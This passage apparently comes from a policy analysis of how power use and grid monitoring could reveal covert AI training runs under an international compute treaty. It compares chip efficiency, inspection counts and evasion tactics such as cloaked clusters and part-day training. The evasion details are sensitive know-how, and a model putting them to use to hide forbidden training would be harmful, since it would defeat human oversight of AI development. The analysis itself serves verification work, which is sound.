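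Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a detailed energy estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI multiplies the H100's rated 700 watts by 2.03 to include other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, then takes three-quarters of the result because chips rarely draw their full rated power, which gives about 1,280 watts per chip.

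Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing the energy by the compute gives 2.2 pJ per operation, close to the 2.3 pJ for H100s in FP8 and near the bottom of the range for BF16. Each H100 would have done about 565 trillion useful operations per second, or 57% of its BF16 peak and 29% of its FP8 peak. Since 57% is higher than even the GPT-3 benchmark reached, FP8 seems more likely, unless the compute estimate is too high. Epoch AI based both the compute and the chip-hours largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague, so this check is weaker than the one for Llama.

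These comparisons suggest that the method is accurate to within a factor of about two for H100s. No published run exists to test it on Rubin.

### Trading time for power

On H100s in BF16, a 10²⁶ run could use 22,000 chips for 100 days or 3,000 chips for two years. Both would consume 97 gigawatt-hours, but the longer run would draw an average of 5.5 megawatts instead of 40. It would also need a much smaller building and far fewer smuggled or undeclared chips.

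Its cost is delay. While the run goes on, other people find better training methods and buy better chips, and someone who starts later may finish sooner with a better model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues worked out the longest run worth starting in *The longest training run* (2022). Imagine a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date and is deciding when to begin. Each day of waiting allows a start with slightly better methods and hardware, but leaves one day less for training. If a run is to last T days, losing one day costs 1/T of the work. Waiting pays as long as the daily rate of progress exceeds 1/T, so the best length is

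longest useful run = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + growth from better methods + spending growth)

The growth rates are yearly and continuously compounded. A threefold yearly improvement, for example, counts as the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The result depends heavily on the rates and on which ones to include:

| Estimate | Hardware per dollar, yearly | Training methods, yearly | Spending, yearly | Longest useful run |
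|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parshall, current rates | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Epoch AI, current rates | 1.35× | 3× | left out | 8.6 months |
| Parshall, under a treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | about two years |

Epoch AI leaves out spending because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run. Its uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Parshall takes the treaty rates from a 2026 paper by Robi Rahman on distributed training. Rahman assumes that an agreement would nearly stop growth in hardware performance and spending, but that methods would still improve by half each year.

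An agreement that slows progress therefore makes covert training harder to detect in one respect, because longer runs can draw less power. A 10²⁶-operation run on Rubins in FP8 would draw about 3 megawatts with a time limit of 4.5 months, but could draw less than 0.6 megawatts with a limit of two years. If the agreement also ended all progress in training methods, the formula would give a limit of more than 11 years, and in practice the working life of the chips or the operator's patience would limit the run.

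A longer run gives inspectors more time to find the site. If they had a 2% chance of finding it each month, they would catch about 6% of runs lasting 100 days and 38% of runs lasting two years. The monthly chance would be lower for a site that draws a seventh as much power, so whether stretching a run helps the operator depends on how much the chance of detection falls as power draw falls. Parshall asks inspectors to find a run within two years, after which he expects its results to have lost much of their value.

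### A fixed limit and a moving frontier

The power draw of the largest training runs has risen steeply, even as chips have become more efficient, because developers have made the runs larger. The tables above don't show this rise because they hold the size of the run constant. The next table compares Epoch AI's estimates for four well-known models with the power that a run of the same size would need on Rubins in FP8 over 100 days.

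| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated power at the time | Same compute on Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.8 MW | 13 kW |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 MW | 0.9 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 22 MW | 1.6 MW |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 110 MW | 14 MW |

From GPT-3 to Grok 3, compute grew about 1,100-fold and power 23-fold. The original runs did not all last 100 days, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable, but the differences are far too large to be due to duration.

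Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives the same rate, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. Power has grown more slowly, at 2.1 times a year with an interval of 1.9 to 2.2, according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to 45 frontier models released since 2010.

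Epoch AI attributes the gap to three changes over ten years: hardware became 12 times as efficient, lower-precision formats brought an eightfold improvement, and runs became four times as long. Together they cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of about 380, or 1.8 per year. Hardware contributed more than precision over that decade, but precision contributed more from the H100 to Rubin.

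Developers will soon be unable to limit power draw by making training runs longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach the limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers who want to keep increasing compute after that will need to run more chips at once. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI and the American electricity research institute EPRI forecast that power draw will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, and that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

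There are few estimates of individual runs for 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ FLOP. At the growth rate of recent years, some developer would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025. One may have done so without outsiders knowing, since companies rarely disclose the size of their runs.

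More is known about the buildings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest in November:

| Site | Capacity for computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

These figures are capacities, not measured loads. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site may run many jobs at once, so its capacity is an upper bound on the power of any single run. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If the whole site trained one model at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it could do about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, more than twice the highest ceiling that researchers have proposed.

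At the largest sites, as in the largest runs, computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI energy use*. These rates equal yearly growth of 3.3-fold in capacity and 2.3-fold in power. The ratio implies that computing per watt improved by about 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's 40% trend for leading chips.

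New Carlisle is an exception. It needs about 1.1 gigawatts for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,600 watts each, which is about what Parshall allows for an actual H100. A developer with enough money and electricity can therefore set a record without especially efficient chips.

### What an agreement would ask inspectors to find

When an agreement sets a fixed compute ceiling, the power draw of frontier runs, including forecast multi-gigawatt runs, is a poor guide to how much power a violation would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the task as verifying that a run's total training compute stays below an agreed threshold. The smallest violation is then a run just above the threshold, and its power draw falls whenever the violator obtains better chips or moves to a shorter number format.

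Covert frontier runs would matter if states set no ceiling on training, or one that rose with the technology, and wanted to know whether a rival was secretly keeping pace. A run that matched the frontier would draw more power each year despite better chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions, developers would probably train in a few large data centres, whereas a developer violating a ban might spread the work across many smaller ones.

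A high limit would combine the two situations. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, legal runs and their power draw could keep growing until the runs reached the limit. After that, a run at the limit would need less power with each new generation of chips.

A run of fixed size takes up a shrinking share of the largest declared sites. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs in a month, and that Microsoft's planned Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4's training compute was about twice the example ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. A violation of that size would use less than half a percent of the Wisconsin site's monthly computing capacity at the end of 2027.

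After an agreement takes effect, the power signature of a covert run would shrink faster if chips kept improving and violators could get them. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, the energy needed for a fixed run would fall by a factor of 5.4 over five years. If it improved by 6% a year, the rate Rahman assumes for hardware price-performance under a treaty, the energy would fall by a factor of only 1.3. Restrictions on new chips would preserve much of the usefulness of power monitoring, although they could not undo the efficiency gains already made.

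A violator may also want to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by a wide margin, because a model trained from scratch with slightly more than that would probably be much weaker than models companies had already trained legally with several hundred times as much. To surpass Grok 4 with similar methods, a violator would need more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take at least 21 megawatts for 100 days on Rubins in FP8. Better training methods would lower both figures.

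Starting from an existing model would lower the energy needed far more. Scher and colleagues' draft limits such further training to 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size on Rubin chips in FP8 would use about 10 megawatt-hours, roughly what one American household uses in a year.

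## Whether efficiency gains offset the rising power of each chip

A Rubin chip draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts at full load, about 4.5 to 6 times as much as an A100. Even so, newer chips make a covert training run of a given size and length harder to find, because the site uses less electricity and gives off less heat. If an operator has a fixed number of chips, switching to newer ones raises the site's power use and heat and makes it easier to find, but the operator also finishes much sooner.

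### Why power per chip cancels out

The argument has four steps:

1. Each new generation of chips draws more power per chip.
2. A site with new chips therefore draws more power than a site with old ones.
3. A larger load is easier to notice.
4. So a violator who switches to new chips is easier to catch.

Step 1 is true, and step 3 usually is. Step 2 assumes that both sites hold the same number of chips. But an operator who wants to do a certain amount of training in a certain time needs fewer chips if each one is faster:

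number of chips = operations per second the run needs ÷ useful operations per second per chip

The site's power is the number of chips times the power per chip, including each chip's share of cooling and other equipment. Power per chip divided by useful operations per second is the energy per operation, so the formula simplifies to:

site power = operations per second the run needs × energy per operation

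The power of a single chip no longer appears. A chip that draws five times the power and does ten times the work halves the site's load. If it did only four times the work, the load would rise by a quarter. What matters is whether speed has grown faster than power:

| Step | Rated power | 16-bit rate | Rate in the fastest training format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | × 1.75 | × 3.2 | × 6.3 |
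| H100 to GB200 | × 1.7 | × 2.5 | × 5.1 |
| GB200 to Rubin | × 1.5 to 1.9 | × 1.6 | × 3.5 |
| A100 to Rubin | × 4.5 to 5.8 | × 13 | × 112 |

The fastest format is BF16 on the A100, FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on the other two chips. When each chip uses its fastest format, speed grew by a larger factor than power from each chip to the next. At 16 bits, speed and power grew by roughly the same factor between the last two chips.

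Scher and Thiergart made the same point in 2024: a constant amount of computation needs less power over time, even though the largest data centres still draw a great deal. Their example is a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They considered that load too small to be much help in finding secret sites. At the same utilisation, about 280 Rubins in FP8 could do as many operations per second as those H100s in BF16, while drawing only about 0.7 megawatts.

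Peak rates may overstate the efficiency gain. NVIDIA projects that four Rubins will train models such as GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 up to 6 times as fast as four Grace Hopper chips, each of which pairs an AI chip of the H100's generation with a general-purpose processor. Rubin's peak FP8 rate is 8.8 times the H100's. NVIDIA assumes 700 watts for each Hopper and 1,800 for each Rubin, 2.6 times as much. On these figures, the energy the chips need for the same training falls by a factor of 2.3, compared with 3.4 at peak rates.

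### The same run in the same time

Completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days takes about 22,000 H100s in BF16 or 1,650 Rubins in FP8. Each Rubin adds 2,500 watts to the site's load, 35% more than an H100, but the operator needs only a thirteenth as many chips. The load therefore falls from 40 megawatts to about 4.

The Rubins would draw more than the H100s only if these figures were badly wrong. At 2,500 watts each, they would match the H100s' energy per operation only if they ran at 4% of their FP8 peak. Even if each Rubin needed 3,500 watts, and the H100s also used FP8 and needed only 1.8 pJ per operation, the bottom of their plausible range, the Rubins would use less energy per operation unless their utilisation fell below 11%. H100s reached 19% utilisation even with DeepSeek-V3.

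The remaining power is concentrated in fewer racks, 23 in this example. Rubin racks require liquid cooling, which lowers the site's overhead. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin.

This is the relevant comparison for an agreement that limits total training compute, because the limit sets the size of the smallest violation.

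### The same number of chips

A violator may be unable to buy as many chips as it wants, particularly if an agreement tracks new chips from the factory. It would then use every chip it had, and a stock of Rubins would draw more power than the same number of H100s.

Epoch AI and Parshall estimate 1,280 to 1,600 watts per H100, which puts 10,000 of them at 13 to 16 megawatts. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site implies 25 megawatts for 10,000 Rubins, but that is probably too low for training. NVIDIA uses the same density, 400 Rubins per megawatt, to illustrate a site that answers users' requests. NVIDIA explains in *Maximizing AI Factory Performance per Watt with NVIDIA DSX MaxLPS* that racks used mainly for training may draw more power on average, so fewer of them fit within a site's supply.

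NVIDIA rates a full rack of 72 Rubins at 227 kilowatts on its highest power setting, or 3,150 watts per chip. A PUE of 1.1 raises this to nearly 3,500 watts, which gives an upper estimate of 35 megawatts for the site. NVIDIA cautions that such ratings are for planning and don't predict what a given job will draw, so the real figure is probably between 25 and 35 megawatts.

The table shows how long 10,000 chips would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

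| Chip and format | Site power (megawatts) | Days | Total energy (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 13 to 16 | 290 | 91 to 112 |
| H100, FP8 | 13 to 16 | 146 | 46 to 56 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 25 to 35 | 72 | 43 to 61 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 25 to 35 | 17 | 10 to 14 |

The Rubin site draws 1.6 to 2.7 times as much power as the H100 site, so anyone looking for large loads is more likely to notice it on any given day. But when training in FP8, it finishes in 17 days and uses between a sixth and an eleventh of the electricity that the H100 site uses over 290 days in BF16.

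If inspectors had a 2% chance each month of finding the H100 site, they would have an 18% chance of catching the run over its 290 days. To have the same chance within 17 days, they would need a 30% chance per month of finding the Rubin site, 15 times as high. Doubling the load seems unlikely to raise the chance that much, unless it takes the site past a level that triggers an automatic check. Inspectors get some extra time because the operator has to build the site before the run starts and may keep it afterwards.

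If the operator instead kept the Rubins training for the full 290 days, the site would draw more power than the H100 site throughout and complete about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, 18 times as many. The hotter-chips argument works best in this case because the site is easier to find, though the violation is also far larger.

It is unclear how scarce chips would be. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The 22,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run are few by comparison. However, a violator using smuggled H100s would forgo the energy savings of newer chips and have to hide a 40-megawatt load.

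The fixed-number case matters for rules that limit or track individual chips. A cap on the number of chips alone would allow more computation with each generation. At equal utilisation, one Rubin in FP8 does as many operations as 18 H100s in BF16. Limits set in H100-equivalents partly correct for this difference.

### The same electricity supply

An operator might instead decide how much power it can draw without being noticed and do as much computing as possible within that limit. Parshall considers sites above about 10 megawatts easy to detect by satellite. The table shows what a 10-megawatt site could do with each chip, using the central estimates of delivered energy for large runs.

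| Chip and format | Chips in 10 megawatts | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 9,400 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, BF16 | 5,400 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, FP8 | 5,500 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| GB200, FP8 | 5,500 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin, FP8 | 4,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 4,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

A site can run fewer Rubins than H100s on the same power load because each Rubin draws more power. Even so, replacing H100s training in BF16 with Rubins training in FP8 raises the amount of training the site can do nearly tenfold.

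With H100s, a 10-megawatt site could not reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ceiling researchers have proposed, within two years. With Rubins in FP8, it could do so in about 14 months, or 19 months if each chip needed 3,500 watts. At 3,500 watts, the Rubins would not reach the ceiling within two years if utilisation fell below about 32%. At 21%, the utilisation GB200s reached with DeepSeek-V3, they would complete about 6.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.

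A rule that triggers an inspection at a certain number of megawatts needs a threshold about ten times lower to catch a given training run on Rubins in FP8 than to catch the same run on H100s in BF16.

A fixed limit on computing speed allows a site less power as chips become more efficient. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit sites above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Ten megawatts of H100s have a peak 16-bit rate of 5.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, below that limit, while ten megawatts of Rubins reach 1.6 × 10¹⁹, above it. To apply the limit, however, an inspector has to know which chips are inside.

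### Training only in 16-bit arithmetic

If an operator used only 16-bit arithmetic, efficiency gains would barely offset the higher power of the newest chips. From the GB200 to Rubin, the 16-bit rate rises by 60%. Site power per chip rises by 38% under NVIDIA's plan, from 1,810 to 2,500 watts, or by 93% if each Rubin needs 3,500 watts.

At the 54% utilisation that H100s reached with GPT-3, a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would draw about 40 megawatts on H100s, 16 on GB200s and between 13 and 19 on Rubins. Replacing GB200s with Rubins could therefore change an operator's power draw by anything from a 14% cut to a 21% increase. The gain from the H100 to the GB200 may also be smaller than these figures suggest, because the H100 figure is at the high end of its range.

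A violator has little reason to train only in 16-bit formats, since developers have already trained large models in FP8 and FP4. An agreement could ban these lower-precision formats, but someone already hiding a forbidden run would be unlikely to obey the ban. The 16-bit case is more useful as an upper estimate of the power load, which might apply if, for example, a violator lacked the skill to keep low-precision training stable.

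An agreement could count two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation toward its limit on total FLOP, but that would not remove the advantage of short formats either. At the peak rates in NVIDIA's site plan, a Rubin site uses about 0.29 pJ for two FP8 operations and 0.63 pJ for one BF16 operation, so a run at the limit would still need less than half as much electricity in FP8 as in BF16.

### Clusters of 16 H100-equivalents

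Parshall estimates that the largest cluster Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared would draw 26 kilowatts with H100s, 18 with air-cooled B200s, and about 15 with two liquid-cooled servers of four GB200s each. He assumes that servers draw 80% of their rated power and that cooling adds 60%.

*NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server manufacturer 2CRSi, puts a server with eight Rubins at about 24 kilowatts. Under the same assumptions, four Rubins, which count as 16 H100-equivalents at 16-bit speed, would draw about 15 kilowatts at the meter, or about 11 kilowatts with efficient liquid cooling that adds only 10% overhead.

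| Cluster | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | Kilowatts at the meter | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 26 | 910 |
| 8 B200s, air-cooled | 18 | 18 | 800 |
| 8 GB200s, liquid-cooled | 20 | 15 | 720 |
| 4 Rubins, liquid-cooled | 16 | 15 | 410 |

The last column assumes 40% utilisation for every chip.

Parshall concludes that newer chips "provide little benefit to an evader" because the most efficient ones need specialised cooling. Desktop machines would not help much either. NVIDIA's DGX Station, which has a single GB300, uses only 10% to 25% less power per H100-equivalent than a server with eight Blackwell chips.

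He is largely right about clusters of equal 16-bit speed. Four Rubins draw about as much as his GB200 cluster, and every Rubin system that NVIDIA and 2CRSi describe needs liquid cooling. But the comparison leaves out how much training each cluster can do. In FP8, the four Rubins do more than twice as many operations per second as the 16 H100s while drawing 40% less power.

The difference is larger for an operator who only wants to match the H100s' training speed. Two Rubins in FP8 would be slightly faster than the 16 H100s and draw about 8 kilowatts instead of 26. A single Rubin in NVFP4, at 30% utilisation, would reach about four-fifths of the H100s' speed and draw roughly 4 kilowatts, the average load of three American homes. A cluster that size still needs liquid cooling but has far less heat to remove. Parshall's judgement therefore does not apply to a limit on total FLOP. He acknowledges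 that more efficient chips would make detection harder, although he expects his broad result to hold.

How many Rubins an undeclared cluster may hold depends on the definition of an H100-equivalent. Besides 16-bit speed, the draft by Scher and colleagues allows a second measure, "total processing performance", on which an H100 scores 15,824. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value. For the H100 and the first Blackwell chips, both measures give the same answer in every format. For Rubin they diverge:

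- At 16 bits, a Rubin scores 4,000 × 16 = 64,000, or 4.0 H100-equivalents.
- At 8 bits, it scores 17,500 × 8 = 140,000, or 8.8 H100-equivalents. The 4-bit score is the same.

The draft does not specify which number format to use when a chip's scores differ. Under the 16-bit count, an operator could keep three Rubins undeclared, and in FP8 they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 months at 40% utilisation. Under the 8-bit count, the operator could keep only one, which would take four and a half years to reach the same total. The draft bases its cluster limit on total processing performance, so negotiators could resolve the ambiguity by specifying that a chip's highest score counts.

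The definition matters for large sites too. Scher and colleagues rate electricity monitoring as useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but not for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. Ten thousand actual H100s draw 13 to 16 megawatts. At 2,500 watts per chip, Rubins with the same rated capacity would draw about 6 megawatts under the 16-bit count and about 3 under the 8-bit count. Inspectors therefore could not assume that every cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws more than 10 megawatts.

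## What the power grid can reveal

Whether a load stands out on the grid depends on its surroundings as well as its size. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, about the same as 20 American homes. That load would stand out at a house but not at a steelworks. More efficient chips shrink the load, so an inspector needs to know where on the grid a smaller load would still stand out. Parshall worked this out for the United States. His results favour the inspector for large runs but not for runs near the lowest ceilings researchers have proposed.

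### From the transmission line to the customer

Electricity leaves a power plant on high-voltage transmission lines. Substations lower the voltage and split the flow, and the last of them send it out on feeders, the lines that run through neighbourhoods. The United States has about 200,000 feeders. A typical one carries around 6 megawatts on three wires, called phases, and small transformers along the way supply the customers. A 26-kilowatt cluster makes up a larger share of the flow at each step closer to the customer:

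| Level of the grid | Typical load or capacity | Share taken by the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line, 345 kilovolts and above | hundreds of megawatts or more | under 0.01% |
| Transmission line, 115 kilovolts | tens of megawatts | about 0.1% |
| Distribution substation | 10 to 100 megawatts | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| One phase of a feeder | about 2 megawatts | 1% at peak, 3% to 5% at the daytime minimum |
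| Transformer for a large building | up to 3 megawatts | 1% or more |
| Transformer for a few homes | 25 to 50 kilowatts | half to more than all |

The feeder figures hold only if the cluster draws from a single phase. If it draws equally from all three, its share is a third as large.

Most feeders already have a monitor at the substation that cuts the power if there is a fault. Parshall estimates that these monitors can be wrong by 6 to 18 kilowatts, a large fraction of the cluster's load. But a constant error matters little when an inspector is looking for a change in load. A meter that always reads 1% low still shows a 26-kilowatt jump as 25.7 kilowatts. On the campus of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.2 kilowatts, although their makers guarantee them only to within 0.5%, or about 5 kilowatts at a load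 of roughly a megawatt.

Clusters are hard to detect mainly because ordinary loads switch on and off all the time. At the same campus transformer, the load jumped by 30 to 53 kilowatts about once a day, usually in the daytime, so a cluster switching on would not stand out. At night the load usually fluctuated by only 3 to 4 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt jump was much easier to see.

Utilities can remove much of this background by comparing meters at different levels. Suppose a feeder delivers 5,000 kilowatts, the customers' meters add up to 4,850, and the wires should lose about 120 as heat. The remaining 30 kilowatts must be going somewhere without a meter. When Parshall tried this on the Caltech network, the unexplained remainder typically fluctuated by 4 to 5 kilowatts, even during the day. The largest ordinary jumps were 19 to 24 kilowatts, still close to the cluster's own power draw. He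 has not tested the method on a utility's feeder, which may have more than a thousand customer meters, and their clocks may not be synchronized.

The comparison also misses any load with its own meter, because that load appears in both totals and cancels out, so it can expose an operator who steals electricity but not one who pays for it.

### Hidden loads that utilities have found

The best-documented search for hidden loads of this size was in British Columbia. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the provincial utility, BC Hydro. Parshall estimates from police files that each farm used 20 to 32 kilowatts for its lamps alone, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 farms. Including fans and cooling raises the estimated use per farm and lowers the count to perhaps 1,200 to 1,700. Before it had smart meters, BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts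 a year.

BC Hydro then installed smart meters and compared their readings with measurements from 9,116 points on its lines, about six per feeder. It credits the smart-meter programme with cutting theft by more than 80%, a figure that an opposition politician disputed. Theft had been falling since 2012, however, and the feeder-by-feeder comparison began only in 2015. Most of the early improvement must therefore have come from the smart meters themselves and from analysis of individual customers and transformers. (These details come from an appendix that, as Parshall discloses, AI wrote.)

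Other utilities have found hidden loads by checking customers' meters. Sacramento's utility gave police the addresses of homes that used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kilowatts, or about a seventh of the load of 16 H100s. In Chelan County, Washington, the utility had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by March 2018. Its methods included watching for sustained spikes in consumption. In Dagestan, in southern Russia, engineers cut the internet connection to two villages without warning, and the load fell by 3.2 megawatts, about as much as 900 mining machines draw.

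These cases show that ordinary utility equipment can detect loads of this size. But almost all involved theft or a business running on a household account, so the utility had its own reason to investigate. A covert operator that paid commercial rates would not give the utility such a reason, so a regulator would have to request the search.

### Clusters on their own meter

A computer cluster whose operator pays the electricity bills still has an unusual pattern of electricity use. Most businesses use far more electricity when they are open than when they are closed, so their load factor, the average load divided by the peak, is around 0.5. A training cluster runs day and night, so its load factor is close to 1.

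Parshall used a 2018 government survey of 6,436 buildings, which represent the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings. About 943,000 of these, give or take 39,000, average more than 25 kilowatts. To find out how many have a flat load, he turned to two other sources, both limited to buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts:

| Source | Buildings | Load factor above 0.9 in a typical month |
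|---|---|---|
| Meter readings, mostly from universities and public buildings | 796 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Government simulation of the national building stock | 492,000 | about 7.5 (0.002%) |

The two shares differ by a factor of several hundred. The simulated share is probably too low, because the simulation relies on standard opening hours and produces almost no flat loads. The measured share may be unrepresentative, because the buildings are not a random sample. If 0.8% is right for the whole country, about 3,700 buildings above 50 kilowatts would look like a computer cluster, which is few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

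Neither source covers buildings that average between 25 and 50 kilowatts. These make up roughly half of the 943,000, and a cluster of 16 H100s would fall in this range. The survey also has no category for data centres, though about 116,000 buildings were reported to have a data-centre room. These rooms also run round the clock, and there are probably more of them now than in 2018.

Most of the necessary data already exist. About 85% of the 20.7 million commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which usually record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour. An operator could make its load look more ordinary by training for only half of each day, but it would need twice as many chips to finish in the same time.

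A match would not prove a violation, because Scher and colleagues' draft permits a lone cluster of this size. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

### Clusters inside larger customers

A cluster is harder to find if it shares a meter with a factory or office block that uses much more electricity. Parshall calls such clusters cloaked. He considers a training run spread over many of them, each training its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanging results with the others. Grid data may not reveal any of these clusters, so he asks how many randomly chosen buildings inspectors would have to visit to have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years.

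His main estimates rest on these assumptions:

- The operator trains on H100s in FP8 at 40% utilisation, without interruption, for the full two years.
- Every host, the customer whose meter the cluster shares, averages at least five times the cluster's load. Anything larger relative to the host would show up in its electricity use.
- Inspectors know how large the clusters are and therefore which customers could hide one.
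- A visit to the right building always uncovers the cluster.

For 16 H100s, the host must average at least 128 kilowatts, and about 235,000 American sites do. If inspectors visit a fraction *f* of them, each cluster escapes with probability 1 − *f*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself once for each cluster. Setting that equal to 5% gives

share of hosts to inspect = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of clusters)

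A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 131 clusters of this size, so inspectors must visit 2.3% of the hosts, or about 5,300 in two years. The table gives the results for three cluster sizes:

| Training run (FLOP) | 16 chips: clusters | 16 chips: inspections a year | 128 chips: clusters | 128 chips: inspections a year | 2,048 chips: clusters | 2,048 chips: inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
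| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more clusters, and finding one cluster is enough to expose the run. Clusters also become easier to find as they grow, since few customers use enough electricity to hide a large one. At the extreme, an entire run of 10²⁷ FLOP at one site would draw 32 megawatts, and only about fifty industrial sites in the country could absorb that much unnoticed. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

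If inspectors don't know the cluster size and small clusters may be inside very large hosts, Parshall's estimates rise to about 40,000 inspections a year for 10²⁵ FLOP, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 800 for 10²⁷. If only half of the visits to the right building succeed, a run spread over many sites takes twice as many inspections.

The fivefold rule is also optimistic. Parshall added a constant load to the records of 804 real meters and flagged any meter whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. This test missed 17% to 26% of the clusters it should have caught. Inspectors would therefore have to return smaller hosts, which are far more numerous, to the pool for random visits, roughly doubling the work again. With both problems, a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 16-chip clusters would require about 10,000 inspections a year, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would require more than 90,000.

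The 95% detection target is a political choice. In Parshall's model, a rational operator breaks the agreement if the chance of being caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). Even at 95%, an operator would therefore break it if the finished model were worth more than 19 times the penalty. Raising the target to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many inspections.

A run spread over 131 buildings would also involve many people, any of whom might report it. Each host would have to cooperate, and a technician would have to visit each cluster about once a year.

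### The same search with newer chips

Parshall expects his broad result to hold for more efficient chips, which his formula lets us check. Four Rubins have about the same 16-bit speed as 16 H100s and draw around 15 kilowatts with their cooling, so a host would need to average only 75 kilowatts. Parshall doesn't say how many customers average more than that, but he counts 1.22 million above about 26 kilowatts and 235,000 above 128. Interpolating between these counts gives roughly 400,000 above 75 kilowatts.

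In FP8 at 40% utilisation, the four Rubins also do more than twice as much training in two years as the 16 H100s. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 60 clusters instead of 131. The inspectors have fewer clusters to find among more possible hosts:

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s: clusters | H100s: inspections a year | Rubins: clusters | Rubins: inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 91,000 | 1 | 190,000 |
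| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 | 6 | 79,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 | 60 | 10,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 590 | 1,000 |

Parshall's own H100 figures start at 10²⁵ FLOP. The top row applies his formula to the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft, which is also the source of his 16-chip limit.

For the larger runs, the number of inspections rises nearly fourfold, the same factor by which the Rubins reduce energy per operation. The two factors match because, in this range, halving a cluster's power roughly doubles the number of customers that could hide it, and doubling its speed halves the number of clusters to find. Either change doubles the number of inspections, which therefore grows about in proportion to the operations a chip performs per joule, whatever the size of the cluster.

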